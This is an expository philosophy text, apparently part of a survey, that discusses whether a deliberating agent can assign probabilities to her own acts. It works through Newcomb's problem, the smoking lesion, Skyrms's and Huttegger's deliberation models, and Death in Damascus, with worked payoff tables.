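Philosophers often measure someone's probability for an event by the most she would pay for a bet on it. If a ticket pays $10 when a certain horse wins and she would pay at most $6 for it, her probability that the horse wins is 0.6. If the ticket paid $30 instead, she would pay at most $18, which again gives 0.6.

The betting method fails when an agent bets on her own act. Suppose she would rather not smoke this evening, but would do so for $4. If a ticket pays $10 if she smokes, she can buy it, smoke and collect the prize, so it is worth up to $6 to her. A ticket that pays $100 is worth up to $96, and one that pays $3 is worth nothing. Dividing the price by the prize gives 0.6, 0.96 and 0 for the same act. These prices depend on the size of the prize and how much she dislikes smoking, so they do not measure how likely she thinks she is to smoke. Spohn argued in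 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between.

Levi and Spohn also thought such probabilities would be useless. If an agent already knows how likely cancer is given each option, learning that she will probably smoke gives her no further reason to smoke or to abstain. Levi added that an agent who is sure she will choose the best option, and sees which one it is, must give the others a probability of zero. They are then no longer possibilities for her, so she has nothing to choose between.

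James Joyce answered Levi in 2002 that the betting argument relies on a faulty way of measuring belief. The ticket gives the agent a new reason to smoke, so it changes the belief it is supposed to measure. She can still have had a probability for smoking before the bet was offered, just as a thimbleful of water has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it. Wlodek Rabinowicz also concluded that year that an agent can predict her own act while deliberating. Alan Hájek agreed in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). A diner who has ordered fish on 19 of her last 20 visits can reasonably expect to order it again while she is still reading the menu. Levi's point about zero probabilities applies only once she has seen which option is best, and even then she may doubt that she will choose it.

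Act probabilities are also hard to avoid. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem gives the million a probability of 0.5 overall, 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. These three probabilities are consistent only if her probability of taking one box is 0.5. If she refuses to give her act a probability, she has to give up one of the three. Levi raised this as an objection to causal decision theory, which uses the overall probability of the million. Joyce denied that the theory requires agents to predict their own acts.

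The betting argument is strongest when the option is a decision. A marksman can sensibly bet on whether he will hit the target, because deciding to hit it does not guarantee that he will. In case two of the smoking lesion, where the lesion overrides some choices to abstain, an agent who has chosen to abstain can give smoking a probability of 0.12. Levi and Spohn's argument instead casts doubt on her probability for the choice itself, which Hedden and others want EDT to condition on.

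An evidentialist could avoid the dispute by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The agent could then have a probability for cancer on the supposition that she smokes without having a probability for smoking. Even an agent who is certain what she will do could still evaluate the alternatives. But the ratio definition ties P(cancer | she smokes) to her other beliefs. Without it, she needs some other reason for using or rejecting the survey figure.

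### Jeffrey's last view and Joyce's answer

Jeffrey eventually denied that Newcomb problems are decisions. He thought that an agent who faces one has so much evidence about how acts like hers correlate with states of the world that she cannot regard her choice as a cause of what happens, and so cannot see herself as choosing freely.

The lesion example shows how such evidence might restrict her. In case one, people with the lesion choose to smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.2. If an agent applies these figures to herself and gives the lesion a probability of q, her probability for smoking is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. However firmly she decides, she cannot become certain of what she will do unless she stops applying the figures to herself.

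Joyce replied that an agent can create evidence about what she will do. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. Once she has decided to smoke, her decision is better evidence that she will smoke than any survey, and it outweighs the earlier correlations. In this sense she is free to believe what she wants about her own immediate acts. Joyce concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions and remain counterexamples to EDT.

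His reply explains how the agent can become certain that she will smoke, but not what she should then believe about the lesion. If she keeps the probability of the lesion given smoking at 0.5, her probability for the lesion rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as she becomes certain, and EDT still favours abstaining. If she thinks her own deliberate choice is no evidence about the lesion, the probability stays at 0.2 and she should smoke.

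### The agent's own point of view

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that EDT needs the conditional probabilities an agent has from her own point of view as she deliberates, which he calls "agentive" probabilities. In earlier work, he described them as probabilities on the supposition that the agent brings the act about afresh, as a free act. A stranger who sees her smoking may infer that she probably has a gene for it. But according to Price, the agent makes a mistake about probability if she infers this from her own choice.

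To separate such cases from Newcomb's problem, Price asks who would do better if people were assigned decision theories at random. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 500 draw a policy of smoking and 500 a policy of abstaining. About 100 in each group have the lesion, so the abstainers are no healthier and only lose the pleasure of smoking. From the agent's point of view, abstaining is therefore no evidence of health. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor can foresee which policy each person has drawn. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, people with a one-box policy average $990,000 and people with a two-box policy average $11,000. Price recommends smoking in the gene case and taking one box in the standard version of Newcomb's problem.

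In case two of the lesion example, the result depends on how we sort people after the draw. If we sort them by what they did, the smokers include 60 people who drew the policy of abstaining but smoked anyway, and smoking again looks like a sign of the lesion. If we sort them by the policy they drew, the lesion is equally common in both groups. For a similar reason, medical researchers often compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. The test therefore suits an evidentialist who conditions on the choice better than one who conditions on the physical act.

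Frank Ramsey had made a broader claim, which Huttegger quotes: "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". If Ramsey is right, taking one box gives the agent no evidence about yesterday's prediction, and under EDT she should take both. Price starts from a similar idea about the agent's point of view but advises taking one box. He keeps the evidential connection between the choice and the million and proposes to count it as causal, since he thinks the purpose of causal beliefs is to guide an agent's conditional probabilities.

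Price defends this with a betting game. God offers a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for correctly betting on heads and $50 for correctly betting on tails. Satan, who can foresee the tosses, truthfully adds that the coin lands tails 99 per cent of the time when this agent bets. The expected value of betting on heads is $50 and of betting on tails $25 if the agent uses the coin's objective chances, but $1 and $49.50 if she uses Satan's information. Lewis held that such foreknowledge should override chance in determining what one believes. Price argues that the same should hold when the coin determines whether the opaque box contains a million and Satan reports that the coin nearly always favours people who take one box.

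A causalist can answer that a one-boxer in this game still passes up $1,000. Price denies that she would have had the million if she had taken both boxes. If the causalist insists on an ordinary notion of causation, under which she would have had it, Price replies that causal beliefs are then a poor guide to action in this unusual case. Lewis thought foreknowledge of chance events raised harder problems than Newcomb's, and he had no firm views about them. His position on chance therefore does not commit him to Price's conclusion, although it leaves him without an account of the coin game.

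An example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Kment describes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, is a problem for Ramsey's claim. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and the payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together determined that she would keep it down.

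| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm is better by $9 in each column, so standard versions of causal decision theory recommend it. But she is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to gain $1 if she does not, so EDT sensibly recommends keeping it down. An evidentialist who accepted Ramsey's claim would have to treat her act as irrelevant to what happened yesterday and would raise her arm. So the claim cannot hold for every deliberating agent.

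Kment proposes that an agent should evaluate her options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her act, by causal decision theory on the opposite assumption, and then take a weighted average of the results. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both on the first assumption and $1,000 less on the second. She should therefore take one box if the first assumption has a weight above about 0.001. The advice thus depends on a question about determinism that most people never settle.

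### Spohn's decision state

Spohn returned to the subject in 2012 with a model he called reflexive, because in it the agent represents her own decision state (her beliefs, desires and intentions) as one of the causes in her situation. An ordinary causal model starts with the act and treats it as set by the agent from outside. In Spohn's model, the decision state causes the act and also influences the prediction.

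If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, being in the state that leads to taking one box causes an expected gain of $990,000, while being in the state that leads to taking both causes an expected gain of $11,000. A causal theorist who evaluates decision states should therefore take one box. Spohn used the same kind of model to argue that a causal theorist can rationally drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. The model does not need act probabilities for this, because the agent compares the effects of the two states without considering how likely she is to be in either.

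The result depends on whether the agent's decision state forms before or after the prediction. If she settled years ago how she would treat such boxes, and the predictor examined her afterwards, her decision state could have causally influenced the prediction. But if she hears of the problem only after the predictor has filled the box, the predictor must have relied on earlier traits that also shaped her later decision. A causalist will say that these traits are the common cause, that she can no longer change them, and that she should take both boxes.

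### Probabilities that change during deliberation

Unlike Levi, Skyrms allows an agent to assign probabilities to her own acts, and he asks how they should change as she deliberates. At the start, each option has some probability of being the one she will finally choose. She calculates each option's value, then raises the probabilities of those that look better and lowers the rest. If her acts are evidence about the world, the new probabilities may change the values, so she calculates again.

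Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, treats an agent's probabilities for her own acts during deliberation as predictions based on how strongly she is now motivated to do each one. Once deliberation has settled, they measure the strength of her remaining motives. He thinks she should act on her causal values only when they reflect all her relevant evidence, including evidence about her own inclinations, and allow her to be confident that she will choose the best option.

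His example is Egan's murder lesion. An agent wants to shoot a king. Three people in ten have a lesion that gives most of them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble, so that they miss. People with the lesion shoot with probability 0.7 and people without it with probability 0.1. Hitting the king is worth 10, missing −10 and refraining 0. At first, the causal expected value of shooting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. She therefore becomes more inclined to shoot, which makes her think the lesion more likely and lowers the value of shooting. Her inclination stops changing when she gives the lesion a probability of 0.5 and shooting is worth 0, the same as refraining.

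Her probability of shooting at that point depends on which conditional probabilities stay fixed. Under what Joyce calls free updating, the probability of the lesion given that she shoots stays at 0.75, and she ends with a 0.6 probability of shooting. Under constrained updating, the probability that she shoots given that she has the lesion stays at 0.7, and she ends with a 0.4 probability of shooting. Free updating suits an agent who thinks the lesion does not limit what she can choose, while constrained updating suits one who thinks the lesion partly causes her choice. Joyce leans towards constrained updating but admits he has no principled argument against free updating.

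The choice between free and constrained updating matters even more to an evidentialist. At the start, shooting has a news value of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5. With free updating this never changes, so she becomes certain that she will refrain. With constrained updating, becoming less inclined to shoot makes the lesion less likely, which raises the news value of shooting. When her probability for shooting falls to 0.175, the probability of the lesion given that she shoots is 0.5 and both options are worth 0, so she remains undecided.

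In Newcomb's problem, free updating leads an evidentialist to take one box, because the probabilities of the million conditional on each act never change. Eells argues that an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires removes the correlation between her act and the million. His argument requires the two conditional probabilities to converge as she learns about herself. According to Huttegger, Skyrms represented this by assuming that the difference between P(million | one box) and P(million | both) shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

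Taking one box has the higher news value whenever this gap is above 0.001, since $1,000,000 × 0.001 = $1,000. For illustration, let p be her probability for taking both boxes and let the gap be 3.92 × p × (1 − p), so that it is 0.98 when p is 0.5. The gap equals 0.001 when p is about 0.00026 or 0.99974. If she starts between these values, taking one box looks better and p falls until it reaches 0.00026. If p fell any further, taking both would look better and p would rise again. She is left almost certain of taking one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, with "nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes fully certain of taking both only if she starts out nearly certain of it.

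### The Nice Demon theorem

Skyrms proves that no model of deliberation makes the evidential and causal values always agree at the end, if deliberation is coherent and the probabilities of states given acts change continuously. Deliberation is coherent if no one could offer the agent a set of bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss.

The proof uses the Nice Demon, which pays 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2 if it has correctly predicted the act, and nothing otherwise. The agent's initial probabilities for the two predictions are 0.9 and 0.1, and coherence requires her to keep assigning probability zero to a mistaken prediction. The news values of the two acts therefore remain 1 and 2 while she is undecided.

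Once an agent is certain that she will perform one act, the other no longer has a news value, so Skyrms uses the news value that each act approaches as she becomes certain.

| At the end of deliberation | News values of Acts 1 and 2 | Causal values of Acts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of Act 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Certain of Act 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

The values differ in both rows, but they favour different acts only in the first. Deliberation can lead the two kinds of agent to different acts. An evidentialist always sees Act 2 as better and moves towards it. A causalist starts out preferring Act 1 and becomes more confident that she will choose it, which gives her even more reason to choose it. She ends up with a payoff of 1, while the evidentialist gets 2.

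Skyrms mentions that one could resist the theorem by arguing that a suitably rational agent could not start with these probabilities. Enough self-knowledge does rule out some starting probabilities. If an agent knows in advance that she will maximise causal expected utility in Newcomb's problem, she must already be certain that she will take both boxes. The news value of taking only one box is then undefined, so the two theories cannot conflict. This resembles Levi's worry that self-prediction leaves the agent nothing to choose between, although here she still has causal values to compare.

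### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger thinks that the agent in Skyrms's model stops deliberating too soon. When her deliberation settles near taking one box, the two options are equally good, but her act is still evidence about whether the million is there. She could therefore learn more by continuing to examine her own attitudes. The model leaves out this possibility because it makes the loss of correlation between her act and the million depend on her becoming certain of an act.

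In Huttegger's model, the agent still moves towards whichever option currently looks better. At the same time, P(million | one box) and P(million | both) move towards each other, however confident she is about her act, and once equal, they stay equal. Suppose they start at 0.99 and 0.01 and the gap halves at each stage. After nine stages the gap is about 0.0019, and taking one box still looks better. After ten it is just under 0.001, so taking both looks better. She may have moved a long way towards one box by then, but as long as she has not become certain of it, she then starts moving towards taking both and ends up certain of doing so.

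Eells replied to Skyrms with a model in which a felt urgency to act pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that a tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not one of the preferences that EDT evaluates, so Eells's model changes the theory. Huttegger's own model adds nothing to the agent's desires, but it makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that she has probabilities for her acts, and Huttegger does not enter the dispute with Levi about this. She must also have access to her own beliefs and desires, and expect her deliberation to reveal nearly everything that connects her choice with the prediction.

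With the usual sums of money, the last assumption must hold almost exactly. If the predictor knows something about the agent that she cannot discover, and this keeps the gap at 0.002, taking one box is still better by $1,000. This is why Huttegger restricts the reconciliation to agents who act with integrity. The disappearance of the correlation is part of his account of what deliberation does for such an agent, and he does not derive it from the rules of probability.

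Coherence also limits the model. In the Nice Demon case, the model would require the agent to give a mistaken prediction some probability after starting with zero. Newcomb's predictor is fallible, which avoids that problem, but a related one can arise. In the simplest version of the model, the agent ends up certain that she will take both boxes and gives the million a probability of 0.5. If she foresaw this, a bettor could buy a ticket from her for one cent that pays $1 if the predictor is wrong, and later sell it back to her for 50 cents. Huttegger attributes the 0.5 to his simplifying assumptions. In a fuller version, she can end up certain that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty, which agrees with her trust in the predictor.

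Much of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem therefore concerns the stage at which the agent should take the relevant probability.

| Author | Probability used | Advice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Given the act, from her own point of view as she deliberates | One box |
| Spohn in 2012 | Given her decision state, which comes before the act | One box |
| Skyrms's evidential model | Given the act, revised as she approaches certainty | Usually stuck close to one box |
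| Huttegger | Given the act, after deliberation has removed the correlation | Both boxes |
| Joyce | Unconditional, once deliberation has settled | Both boxes |

### Death in Damascus

Taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there, so once the correlation is gone, the probability the agent gives the million does not matter. Khan tests Huttegger's model on a problem in which neither act is better in every case. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people reliably, has already written down where he will be. Surviving has a value of 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

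| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99 per cent of the time, staying has a news value of 0.1 and fleeing has a news value of −0.9, so EDT initially recommends staying. A causalist wavers, because leaning towards either city makes the other look safer. The two acts have equal causal value when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. Khan reports that a causalist who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends with a 0.474 probability of fleeing. With free updating, the payoffs above and a reliability of 0.99 give a probability of about 0.45 instead, but her argument does not depend on the exact figure.

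She then asks whether an evidentialist using Huttegger's model would reach the same end point. Fleeing and staying have equal news value whenever P(Aleppo | stay) and P(Aleppo | flee) add up to 0.9. Staying is better when the total is higher, and fleeing is better when it is lower. Khan finds it most plausible that the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed and meet at their average. Their total then stays constant, so their starting values determine the outcome. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99, the total is 1 and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. If they start at 0.01 and 0.79, the total is 0.8 and she becomes certain that she will flee.

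She could end at 0.474 on this path only if the total was exactly 0.9 and she gave fleeing a probability of 0.474 from the start, and then deliberation would have contributed nothing. If the probabilities approached each other in some other way, she could reach 0.474 from a different starting probability, but only if the two processes ran at exactly the right relative speeds. In Newcomb's problem, the options are equally good when the difference between the conditional probabilities is 0.001. Any process that reduces the difference to zero must pass through 0.001, so the details of the process don't matter in that problem.

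The failure to agree matters less for what Tereza does than for what she believes. When the causalist's deliberation settles, staying and fleeing have the same value and she may do either, so she need not criticise the evidentialist for staying. But the evidentialist who starts from 0.01 and 0.99 ends up certain that she will stay while giving Death only an even chance of being in Damascus. This is hard to reconcile with her belief that he predicts people reliably. If she instead concluded from her certainty that Death was in Damascus whatever she did, fleeing would be worth 9 and staying 0, and she would start to waver as the causalist does.
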